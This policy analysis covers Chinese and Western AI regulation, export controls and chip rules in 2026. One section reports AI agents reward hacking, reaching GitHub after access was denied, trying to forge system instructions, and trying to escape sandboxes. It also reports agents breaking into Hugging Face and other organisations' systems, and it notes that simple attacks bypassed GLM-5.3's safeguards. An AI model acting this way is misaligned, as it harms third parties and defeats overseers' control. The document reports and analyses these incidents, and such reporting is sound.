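On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safety controls. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Selected security partners got access first. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reported that Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code for flaws.

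Z.ai had reason to be cautious. Baptista and Chen report that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming security flaws, slightly more than Anthropic's Mythos 5. It was weaker at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench compared with Mythos 5's 78.0%. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, it still solved 105 of 869 tasks on a related test within two hours, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2. None of the Chinese rules described above required a delay for this reason, so Z.ai's delay looks voluntary.

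Along with the model, Z.ai opened a public ledger of the flaws it had helped to find. On 18 August the ledger listed 2,436 findings in 269 open-source projects, including 1,097 rated high or critical. The security company Clouditera had submitted 56% of the findings, and laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities several hundred more. Z.ai had disclosed only 53 findings, about 2%, and withheld the details of the rest.

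A two-week pause was very short for a backlog of that size. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who have to confirm a flaw, write a fix and persuade users to install it. Once Z.ai released the weights in August, anyone with enough hardware could use the model to look for the same flaws. It isn't known how many flaws the projects had fixed by then.

The review doesn't seem to have produced strong safeguards either. On 17 September CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues published the paper for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so the comparison is not neutral. But SaferAI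 had found no refusals in GLM-5.2, so weak safeguards in its successor are easy to believe.

The ledger has since disappeared from Z.ai's website, and the company now says it will publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. It had maintained that the ledger listed only flaws already public. That would be consistent with the 53 disclosed findings if the ledger gave only totals for the rest. Colville takes the change as a sign that the government controls disclosure channels even when a laboratory wants to disclose.

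That is probably right, but Colville cites no official order. Z.ai may have moved the list on its own initiative to avoid trouble under the 2021 rules. Either way, outsiders have lost a ledger that showed roughly how many serious flaws GLM-5.3 had helped to find and who had reported them. A state database normally lists flaws one by one, so it may not show which ones the model helped to find. Foreign researchers have linked one of these databases, CNNVD, to China's Ministry of State Security, and fear that intelligence officers could use unpublished flaws before anyone fixes them. It isn't clear which databases Z.ai uses.

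### What Chinese papers admit about agents

Since the incident reports aren't public, outsiders depend largely on developers' technical papers. Colville reviewed the papers that Chinese laboratories published in 2026 and found that all the laboratories were struggling with reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. Alibaba's Qwen team concluded in June that this can't be fixed like an ordinary bug, because training always rewards an imperfect measure of what the developer wants.

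The admissions differ a lot in detail:

- DeepSeek disclosed the most. Its model reached the code-sharing site GitHub through other channels after the developers had denied it access, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems.
- Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems in early training because more capable agents "explore more aggressively". It didn't mention the model's tendency to look for answers outside the sandbox, the closed environment in which a developer tests an agent.
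- Z.ai and Xiaomi reported that agents had used available network connections to look for answers outside the test.
- MiniMax discussed reward hacking in mathematical proofs and in chatbots, but not whether its agents had tried to leave a sandbox.

Alibaba also tested other companies' models. In a paper from late September, GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave the sandbox to find answers, ahead of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Alibaba's own Qwen3.8 also tried. The study didn't measure whether the attempts worked.

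No Chinese laboratory has reported that an agent broke out of a properly configured sandbox or caused a security incident at another company. Colville found no evidence of this from outside evaluators either. When the American start-up Frontier Security tested K3 in August, the model went straight to GitHub, but a misconfigured sandbox had let it reach a list of websites. Reports that K3 escaped a British test environment probably concern the same test, in which case "escaped" is too strong.

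OpenAI had a far worse incident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, its agents got out through an internal package manager, a software installation tool with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI published an account, and Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems, 凤凰网 reports.

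This does not prove that American companies disclose everything. The public first learned of the break-in from Hugging Face, and only later from OpenAI. No federal law guarantees such disclosure, but the victim could speak publicly, and journalists could then press OpenAI for details. Outside testers can also disclose incidents. The British AISI reported unauthorised online actions by agents running OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

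In China, both the developer and the victim would report a serious incident to the authorities, and either might then decide it was wiser to say nothing in public. Colville adds that public information about emergencies of all kinds has declined under Xi Jinping. A victim abroad could still speak freely. The lack of a known Chinese case like the one at Hugging Face is therefore weak evidence that there hasn't been one, especially for incidents that stay inside China.

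### California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act

California and the EU do tie legal duties to a model's power, which they measure partly by training compute. This is how their rules compare with China's:

| | Applies to | Main duties | Incident reports go to | Chinese open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI rules | Services for the mainland public | Registration, content tests, labels | The authorities, under separate cybersecurity rules | Bound at home, probably not for weights posted abroad |
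| Framework 3.0 | AI development and use in general | None that bind | – | Guidance only |
| SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties for developers above $500 million in revenue | Report on each new model; for larger companies, a safety framework and risk assessments | California's Office of Emergency Services | Probably none bound yet |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties for those posing systemic risk | Documentation; for systemic risk, tests, risk reduction and security | The EU's AI Office | Bound, at least for the largest models |

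SB 53 doesn't exempt foreign companies or open weights, but it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that the largest Chinese models used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of that threshold. By the usual rule of thumb, Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. That is several times what large models typically use, although heavy reinforcement learning could add to the total compute.

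California's law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, but the reports stay confidential. A loss of control counts only if someone died or was injured. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to evade its controls, except in tests designed to provoke such behaviour. It is arguable whether the break-in at Hugging Face would qualify. In its handling of incidents, the law is closer to China's than the two political systems might suggest, because the government is told first and the public may not learn any specifics.

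The EU's AI Act matters more for Chinese developers. It applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including by offering it for download, wherever the company is based. Open-source models are exempt from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk, which the law presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Moonshot's K3 almost certainly exceeds that threshold, since it would need only about 16 trillion training tokens to do so. If it does, Moonshot would have to test the model for systemic risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

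METR has written an example of the safety framework that the EU's code of practice calls for, with steps for identifying and analysing risks and deciding which to accept. Signing the code is voluntary, and the first signatories in August 2025 did not include any Chinese model developers. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with EU law in some other way.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers, but it would have difficulty collecting a fine from a Hangzhou start-up with no European office. The Commission could also order a model off the EU market, though copies would remain on private machines. Alibaba and Tencent have much more to lose because they do business in Europe.

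### Does China regulate AI more than the United States?

Mint notes that many Chinese safeguards come from the government and don't depend on companies' promises, and that they cover algorithms, generative AI, synthetic content and agents. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can keep a chatbot off the market until it is satisfied. The US has no comparable federal approval for AI services. Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, warned on 1 September about frontier models that get around sandboxes and attack real systems, so officials are no longer concerned only about speech. In late 2025 an op-ed in *Nature* argued that China leads the world in AI governance and that other countries should engage with it.

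Lingua Sinica replied to that op-ed that this regulation hadn't fixed basic safety failures, such as chatbots that give out recipes for poisons. It argues that Beijing sees AI first as a way to raise China's standing, and that companies and local governments often put growth before safety. It cites a self-driving test car that ran over two pedestrians in Hunan although China already had standards for such cars. One accident is weak evidence about a whole system, and this one involved a car rather than a language model. The poison recipes are stronger evidence because content rules ought to catch that kind of output.

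Official priorities also give the critics some support. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led benchmark for large models that covers concerns such as data leaks and false answers. AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank recognised the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. The same think tank found that most coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. That was before the incidents of 2026, and Framework 3.0 suggests that official thinking has since changed.

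China regulates AI services more tightly than the US does, but the critics are right that a Chinese developer can meet every content rule at home and then post a model abroad without having tested whether it can carry out a cyberattack. This is the most important gap for open weights, and American federal law has it too. The agent-safety standard could narrow the gap in China if the drafters require tests for dangerous abilities before release. If it covers only organisations that run agents, it will have little effect on someone who downloads the weights in another country.

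## China's proposed export controls on AI models

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48, a draft that would add the weights of the country's largest and best AI models to its export-control list. Companies would need a licence to send these weights abroad, but the ministries promise near-automatic approval for open-source releases and would not restrict hosted access.

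### What the ministries proposed

Since 2001 China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the July 2025 version, counts it among China's three main export-control lists. The other two cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. According to ChinaTalk, recent additions to the catalogue have mostly come from fields where China dominates world production, such as rare earths, magnets and battery materials.

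Announcement 48 would add 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. Six of the AI entries are bans and 17 are licence requirements, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm. The bans would cover:

- large models that provide services after training on China's "core data";
- AI tools that write malicious code and keep changing it to avoid detection, if they could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems;
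- high-performance agents intended mainly for such sensitive systems;
- some systems for detecting AI-generated media, if their main use is protecting data that crosses China's borders.

The licence requirements are more varied. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists the core technology of leading models, several agent technologies, AI-assisted searches for software flaws, and designs for certain AI and memory chips. It also lists methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, voiceprint recognition, and translation technology for Chinese and minority languages.

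The public could comment until 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have adopted the list by 5 December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still calls it a consultation draft, but the law firm seems to have written the article during the comment period. MOFCOM was collecting comments on the previous revision in January 2025, and it took effect on 15 July. At that pace, Announcement 48 would take effect in the spring of 2027.

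The proposal's registration requirement already applies. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with MOFCOM before exporting any of the 40 technologies, including when an export had begun but wasn't finished. They must name the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected price, according to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). ChinaTalk found no earlier revision that came with a registration requirement. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) reports that companies only have to file the registration and don't need approval. Registration lets MOFCOM see what companies are exporting before it decides what to restrict.

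### Core data and important data

Press reports disagree about whether training data alone would subject a model to the export restrictions. KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026) reported a ban on exporting the core technology of models trained on "sensitive national data". The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reported that the restrictions would apply to models trained on "important data" only if they also had at least two trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking.

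The annex to the announcement lists these controls as three separate entries, as Jincheng Tongda & Neal, Akin and National Law Review all explain. The first would ban the export of models of any size that are trained on core data and used to provide services. The second would require a licence to export models of any size trained on important data, unless an exclusion applied. The third covers the core technology of very large or highly ranked models, whatever data they were trained on. The Straits Times merged the second and third entries, while KSAT's wording does not clearly distinguish the first from the second.

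Chinese data law treats core data as more sensitive than important data. China's internet regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Developers may have trouble telling whether they hold any, because only some industries have detailed rules on what counts. The car industry's rules are the most developed, according to Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制* (2026), a legal guide for Chinese manufacturers.

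That entry would not cover a model trained on important data if the data was lawfully available to the public. It also would not cover a model that met four conditions: important data made up no more than 0.1% of the training data, the important data had not substantially improved the model's ability to help develop core technologies in the field concerned, the developer had taken the necessary security measures, and the model did not reproduce the data in its answers. If regulators count the share in tokens, a developer could include up to 33 billion tokens of important data in a training set of 33 trillion, so the other three conditions may matter more than the percentage.

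The controls would apply even if the training data never left China. A company that trained a small model on power-grid records kept in Shanghai could still need a licence to send the weights to Singapore if regulators class the records as important data.

### Three tests for licensed models

For the core technology of large models, the ministries propose three tests, and meeting any one of them is enough to require a licence:

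1. The developer used at least 10²⁶ FLOP of computation.
2. The model has at least two trillion parameters.
3. It ranks among the top ten in the world on public evaluations at the time of export.

Core technology includes the weights and key checkpoints (saved versions of the model), the source code, the architecture, and methods for making training and operation more efficient. Sending only the training code abroad could therefore require a licence.

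The compute threshold matches the figure in a US executive order of 2023 and in California's SB 53. The largest Chinese models had reached only about a fifth of it by October. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B shows how far away the threshold is. As its name indicates, the model has 2.4 trillion total parameters and 95 billion active ones. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per active parameter per token), Alibaba would have needed

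10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 9.5 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 1.75 × 10¹⁴ tokens,

or about 175 trillion. With 35 trillion tokens, the same model would use 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as the largest Chinese training runs. It fails the compute test by a wide margin but meets the size test with 400 billion parameters to spare, so new core technology from it would need a licence. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, meets the size test too.

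The compute test may start to matter fairly soon. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models with five to ten trillion parameters. If a ten-trillion-parameter model used the same share of its parameters for each token as Qwen3.8 does, it would have about 400 billion active parameters and reach 10²⁶ FLOP after training on some 42 trillion tokens. That is not much more data than the 35 trillion tokens in the example, but Alibaba would need about five times as much computing power as in that example.

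Epoch AI counts only four Chinese models that had passed two trillion parameters by 20 October: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen3.8. DeepSeek and Z.ai had none, although both had models near or above one trillion. ChinaTalk points out that a developer could stay under the limit on purpose. A model with 1.9 trillion parameters might be as good as one with two trillion.

Size is also a poor measure of danger. In September, CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, but it has fewer than two trillion parameters. It would need a licence only if it ranked in the top ten or fell under another entry, such as the one on AI-assisted searches for software flaws.

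The ranking test could bring many smaller models under the controls. The draft does not specify an official ranking. ChinaTalk reports that rankings may come from major testing organisations or large industrial platforms, in China or abroad, and may measure overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or something else. A model could therefore need a licence because it ranked among the ten safest. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash has only 552 billion parameters, but a cheap and popular model of that size could easily be among the ten most used.

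Companies would find it hard to plan releases around a licence requirement that depends on whether a model ranks in the top ten. Rankings disagree, and a model may enter or leave the top ten while the company is preparing to publish it. If a competitor releases a better model the day before, the company may no longer need the licence it has applied for. DeepSeek's release policy has a similar weakness, since the same model can face different conditions in July and December.

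### What counts as an export

For MOFCOM, the main question is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to somewhere outside it. The ministry gave examples in its answers to reporters, which IT之家 reprinted, and the law firms have filled in some of the details. For a model that meets one of the three tests, the proposed rules would work like this:

| How foreign users get the model | Proposed treatment |
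|---|---|
| Through an API, app or website, with the weights in China | Not an export of the model |
| As a lightweight version on a phone or computer | Not an export of the model, but "lightweight" is undefined |
| From the developer's own cloud servers abroad | An export, with automatic licensing possible |
| On a foreign customer's servers | An export that needs an ordinary licence |
| As newly published open weights | An export, with automatic licensing promised |
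| As weights that were already public | Outside the controls |

A customer in Brazil who sends questions to a model in Hangzhou gets answers but not the technology. If the developer moves the weights to a data centre in São Paulo to make the service faster, it exports them, even though the customer still gets only answers and the developer still controls the servers. National Law Review therefore advises companies to document what they actually transfer, since calling something a hosted service doesn't determine whether it involves an export. MOFCOM has not said whether servers that a developer rents abroad count as its own cloud, which matters to Chinese companies that depend on rented foreign computing power.

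The exemption for public technology covers Kimi K3 and the open version of Qwen3.8-Max, because anyone could download their weights before October. It doesn't cover material the developers haven't released, so Moonshot would still need a licence to send K3's unpublished training code to a foreign partner if that code counts as core technology. It also doesn't cover the first release of a new model, because the weights aren't public until then.

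As drafted, these rules could encourage open releases, because publishing a model's weights might be the quickest way to supply them to even one foreign company. The Straits Times reports that Z.ai offers its models through foreign cloud services such as Amazon's. If Z.ai developed a closed model that met one of the tests, it would probably need an ordinary licence to put the weights on Amazon's servers. But if it first published the weights under an automatic licence, the exemption for public technology would apply, and Amazon could run the model without a further licence.

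### Licences for open-source releases

The ordinary licensing procedure suits a sale to a known buyer. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the exporter must ask the local commerce authority for a letter of intent before any serious negotiation, and the authorities have 30 working days to decide. The exporter can then negotiate and sign a contract. It then applies for the licence, and that decision may take another 15 working days. The two official steps can take nine weeks, not counting the negotiations.

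Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the model. An open release also has no single buyer, no negotiation and usually no price, so a company could not meaningfully complete the ordinary paperwork.

MOFCOM's answer is automatic licensing, which it says would basically let companies export as soon as they have reported the export. It offers the same treatment to joint research that uses foreign resources and to Chinese companies that build and operate their own computing centres abroad. But the ministries have not yet published the procedure or said which open-source releases would qualify. ChinaTalk noticed that the interim registration form includes a question about exports without a contract, which may be meant for open releases.

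Even if licences were granted automatically, the government would learn about a release early enough for officials to ask the company to delay it. However, the proposal would not require developers to submit safety results with their applications, or require officials to check for dangerous abilities.

It may also be hard for outsiders to find out how officials use this power. Mondaq's *全球监管变局下中国科技企业出海合规* (2025), by Chinese trade lawyers, describes licences for restricted technology as rare in practice and notes that the public can't look up the decisions. If officials discouraged a company from applying, there might be no public refusal.

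### Did Moonshot have to register K3.1 Pro?

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 19 days after registration became compulsory. The model has around three trillion parameters, so it meets the size test. Its weights were new, so the exemption for public technology did not apply.

Companies must register four kinds of event: transferring ownership of technology abroad, licensing technology in China for use abroad, passing its ownership or control to a foreign party, and anything else that MOFCOM specifies. None of these mentions open-source releases by name, so it is unclear whether companies must register the publication of model weights. But an open licence permits people in other countries to use the model, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of model weights as an example of licensing technology for use abroad.

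Other companies' conduct supports this reading. On 22 October a social media account of China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Neither company had a model above two trillion parameters by Epoch AI's count. They may have registered because of a top-ten ranking, because of another entry on the list, or as a precaution. If they had to register, Moonshot almost certainly did too.

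No public source confirms that Moonshot registered. The broadcaster's announcement didn't mention Moonshot, but it came the day before K3.1 Pro's launch, so the omission means little. Moonshot released the weights on the promised date, which would be easy if registration is only a filing. The case therefore doesn't show how an approval requirement would affect an open-weight release.

### TikTok and Manus

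China had used the catalogue to restrict AI technology before. In August 2020 it added interactive AI interfaces and "personalised information push services based on data analysis", the kind of technology behind TikTok's recommendations. The first Trump administration had just threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the app's US assets. After the listing, a sale that included the recommendation technology would need Beijing's permission.

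The 2020 entry is worded so broadly that it could cover many internet companies' recommendation systems. Yet the lawyers writing for Mondaq had seen few companies apply for licences. In their experience, officials decide case by case and may consider a company's prominence, its influence on public opinion and the state of world politics, as well as the technology. If MOFCOM treats AI models the same way, developers will be able to use the three tests to judge when they might need permission, but not to predict whether they will get it.

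In a more recent case, Meta signed a deal in December 2025 to buy Manus, an AI agent start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. ChinaTalk recounts that MOFCOM reviewed the sale, and that a security review led by the state planning agency then forced the parties to reverse it.

According to ChinaTalk, the new rules turn that decision into a general policy. Exporters must already register any change that gives a foreign party ownership or control of listed technology in China. Once the list takes effect, such a deal would need a licence, and moving the company abroad first would not avoid the controls. The rules also address an old disagreement among local commerce departments about whether buying a company's shares could count as a technology export.

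Announcement 48 doesn't define "actual controller" or address the offshore holding structures that many Chinese technology companies use to raise foreign money. Buying a small stake without gaining control would not normally trigger the rule. The rule also wouldn't cover a start-up whose agents fall below the technical thresholds, though the government could still review its sale on security grounds, as it did with Manus.

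Officials also worry about companies that leave under American pressure. *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management*, a commentary in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, cites a Chinese maker of AI video tools that closed its Shenzhen company and moved its whole team and technology to the United States. The commentary blames an August 2023 US order restricting American investment in Chinese AI, which led some US funds to demand that their portfolio companies leave China.

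### Beijing's debate on openness

In July 2026 there were reports that regulators were discussing graded export controls with China's main AI companies. According to the Mondaq guide for manufacturers, the talks covered exports of model weights and cross-border transfers of core training data. In the same month Xi Jinping publicly urged support for open source, though he also warned about the advance of AI. Open-source releases are one of the main ways foreigners get Chinese models, and the controls under discussion would limit foreign access.

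The October draft would control exports of AI models but let companies go on selling hosted access abroad and leave their published models outside the controls. These exemptions suit the major companies well, and MOFCOM says it consulted them beforehand, along with research institutes and industry groups. The promise of automatic licensing also protects the international reputation that Chinese developers have built with open weights. No public record shows who argued for which exemption, so it is only a guess that the companies or Xi's speech softened an earlier, stricter plan.

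MOFCOM also promises additional help with technology exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China has promoted, if the exports are for training, technology sharing or joint rule-making. This could give developing countries a reason to join, since members could get Chinese technology more easily than non-members. Open weights can't provide that incentive because non-members can download them too.

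Uncertainty about the rules gives developers a reason to release models quickly. ChinaTalk expects some companies to release their largest models before the final rules arrive, because models already public by then will be exempt. Developers could instead keep a model closed and sell access from China, which would require no model-export licence regardless of the final rules. Alibaba did this with Qwen4-Max a month after the draft, although it had often kept its largest models closed before.

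### Safety, know-how or bargaining?

MOFCOM presents the AI entries as a safety measure. It warns that "non-state actors or malicious entities" could use tools that generate malicious code to attack critical infrastructure, defence or government systems, as Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reported. This concern explains fairly well both the ban on such tools and the licences for technology that finds software flaws.

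The aim of preventing misuse explains the rules on large models less well. A developer would need an ordinary licence to deliver weights to one known hospital abroad, but could expect automatic approval to publish the same weights to everyone, including hackers. A rule designed mainly to prevent misuse would treat the public release more strictly. There is also no obvious misuse-related reason to restrict a model because it ranks among the world's safest or most efficiently trained.

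Those features make more sense if the aim is to protect know-how. Hosted access earns money abroad without revealing how a model works, and the draft does not restrict it. MOFCOM also says it will take technologies off the list once they are no longer advanced, which suggests it cares about China's lead. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, Chinese analysts talk openly about preventing the outflow of core technologies.

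Open weights give away know-how too, but developers usually keep the training data and code private, and these are harder to reconstruct. ChinaTalk sorts the entries on frontier models, chips and clusters mainly under intellectual property, and those on training data and hacking mainly under state security. It also quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi described protecting intellectual property as a matter of national security, so officials may not see the two aims as separate.

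Others see the draft as a bargaining tool. *陸收緊AI大模型技術出口 反擊美國封鎖人工智慧晶片* (2026), from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, called it a counter to US chip controls. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura told The Straits Times that Beijing was signalling it would not stay passive just because relations with the West were steadier. MOFCOM denies targeting any country, but it issued the draft in the same week as new controls on drone parts and tunnel-boring machines, and the TikTok listing had shown how useful the catalogue can be in a dispute.

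AI models give Beijing less leverage than rare earths do. A foreign company that loses access to the next Kimi model can keep using the previous one or buy access to an American model. Beijing has more power over deals like the Manus sale, where the buyer wants the team and its unpublished technology, and over cloud companies that want to host new closed models.

Protecting know-how therefore best explains the large-model rules, while safety better explains the hacking entries. The conditions for automatic licensing could change that assessment. China will have a binding safety check on open releases if the ministries require developers to test for dangerous abilities before publishing weights. If the ministries require only a form, developers will be able to export the most capable models as easily as before, except that they will have to notify the government first.

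## US controls on AI chips and their effect on Chinese developers

The US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Since 19 November 2026 it has also limited how much computing power Chinese companies can rent in other countries. It cites national security for both measures. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether the controls also make dangerous AI less likely, and most of the causal claims on either side are untested.

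### The rules from 2022 to 2025

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. It covered advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them and the equipment for making them (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The stated aim was to keep China from using such technology to modernise its military. Whether the rule covered a chip depended partly on how fast the chip exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, began selling Chinese customers versions with slower connections.

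In October 2023 BIS replaced its connection speed criterion with performance density, which is computing power relative to chip size. It also extended the licence requirements to 43 countries to make resale harder, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Companies headquartered in China now needed a licence wherever they operated, so a Chinese company couldn't avoid the rule by having chips delivered to a subsidiary in Singapore. Some exporters later doubted that the headquarters rule still applied, but BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

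The most ambitious US chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), never took effect in practice. The Biden administration published it in January 2025, in its last days in office. The AI Diffusion Rule, as it is known, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with 18 close allies in a top tier and caps on what most other countries could buy. It would also have controlled the weights of certain advanced closed models, but not open weights. China's draft of October 2026 would cover open weights, though it promises that licences will be easy to get.

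The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026 along with the control on model weights. The US control list therefore no longer covers model weights, just as China proposes to start controlling them. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that, alongside the May announcement, BIS warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking US rules, and that training a model for a Chinese company in a foreign data centre was a warning sign of possible military use. BIS did not ban such training outright, and Chinese companies soon did much more of it.

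### H200 chips

In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips but still powerful enough to train large models. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped for use in the United States. Buyers also had to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) also lists independent testing of the chips and a 25% tariff as conditions. None of these conditions concerns the safety of the models a buyer trains, so a Chinese developer that publishes thorough dangerous-capability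 tests gets no better access to chips than one that publishes nothing.

By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, across 21 applications. That was about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million chips Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. Tencent and its subsidiaries could buy 150,000, Alibaba 75,000 and Baidu 43,000, according to the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The US Defense Department has identified all three as having ties to the Chinese military.

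Far fewer chips reached Chinese data centres. South China Morning Post's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain trivial despite approvals* reported that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that "very few" had shipped. Sales then picked up, and Nvidia took in $2.4 billion from licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October. But Beijing restricts imports because it wants Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. Around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, and several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

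On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping these chips to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the company gave no reason. Nvidia also hasn't said whether the halt is permanent. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had lobbied hardest for sales to China, had left the previous week. For several months, then, Beijing was probably holding back more of the H200s Washington had approved than Washington was.

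### Renting chips abroad

Chinese developers may still be able to rent time on chips they can't buy. *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (The Irish Times, November 2025), citing people with direct knowledge, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in South-East Asia, in leased data centres owned by non-Chinese companies. The practice had grown steadily since April 2025, when the US restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China. DeepSeek was an exception, and trained in China on a large stock of Nvidia chips acquired before the bans.

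BIS's rule on remote access, published on 19 November 2026, is meant to end most of this. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). The rule also covers Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate, and companies from Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo.

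TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 manages about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. The threshold is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s.

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips would also exceed it.

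About 750 H100s are very few for training a leading model. Together they have a peak of about 7.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Large training runs reach perhaps 40% of the peak, or 3 × 10¹⁷. The largest Chinese models used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a run of that size would take

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 6.7 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 770 days. Using 8-bit arithmetic throughout could roughly halve the time, but the model would still take a year to train and would probably be out of date on release. To finish in three months with 16-bit arithmetic, a developer would need about 6,500 H100s.

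Renting several small clusters doesn't avoid the rule if a developer trains one model across them. The clusters have to be connected for that, and data centres count together if they are networked to work as one, even over digital links, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule also covers hiring a foreign company to do the training if the exporter has reason to know about it.

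A second limit applies even below the threshold. BIS says its 2023 rule already required a licence if a Chinese company was a data centre's main remote user, with more than half of its computing power. To rent 750 H100s without a licence, a Chinese company would therefore need a centre with at least 1,500 of them and other customers for the rest.

The threshold is much less of an obstacle to running finished models. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up about 2,800 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy needs at least 35 chips, and 750 chips could hold about 20 copies. Separate copies don't need to be linked, so a developer could serve foreign customers from many unconnected centres. *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of the research firm's findings, reports that the firm expects Chinese companies to train their models at home and run them overseas. China's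 draft export list might complicate this, since it treats moving weights to servers abroad as an export.

The rule has some large gaps. It doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest videos or products. But it requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the US, because the US thinks chips are especially likely to be diverted from these countries to others.

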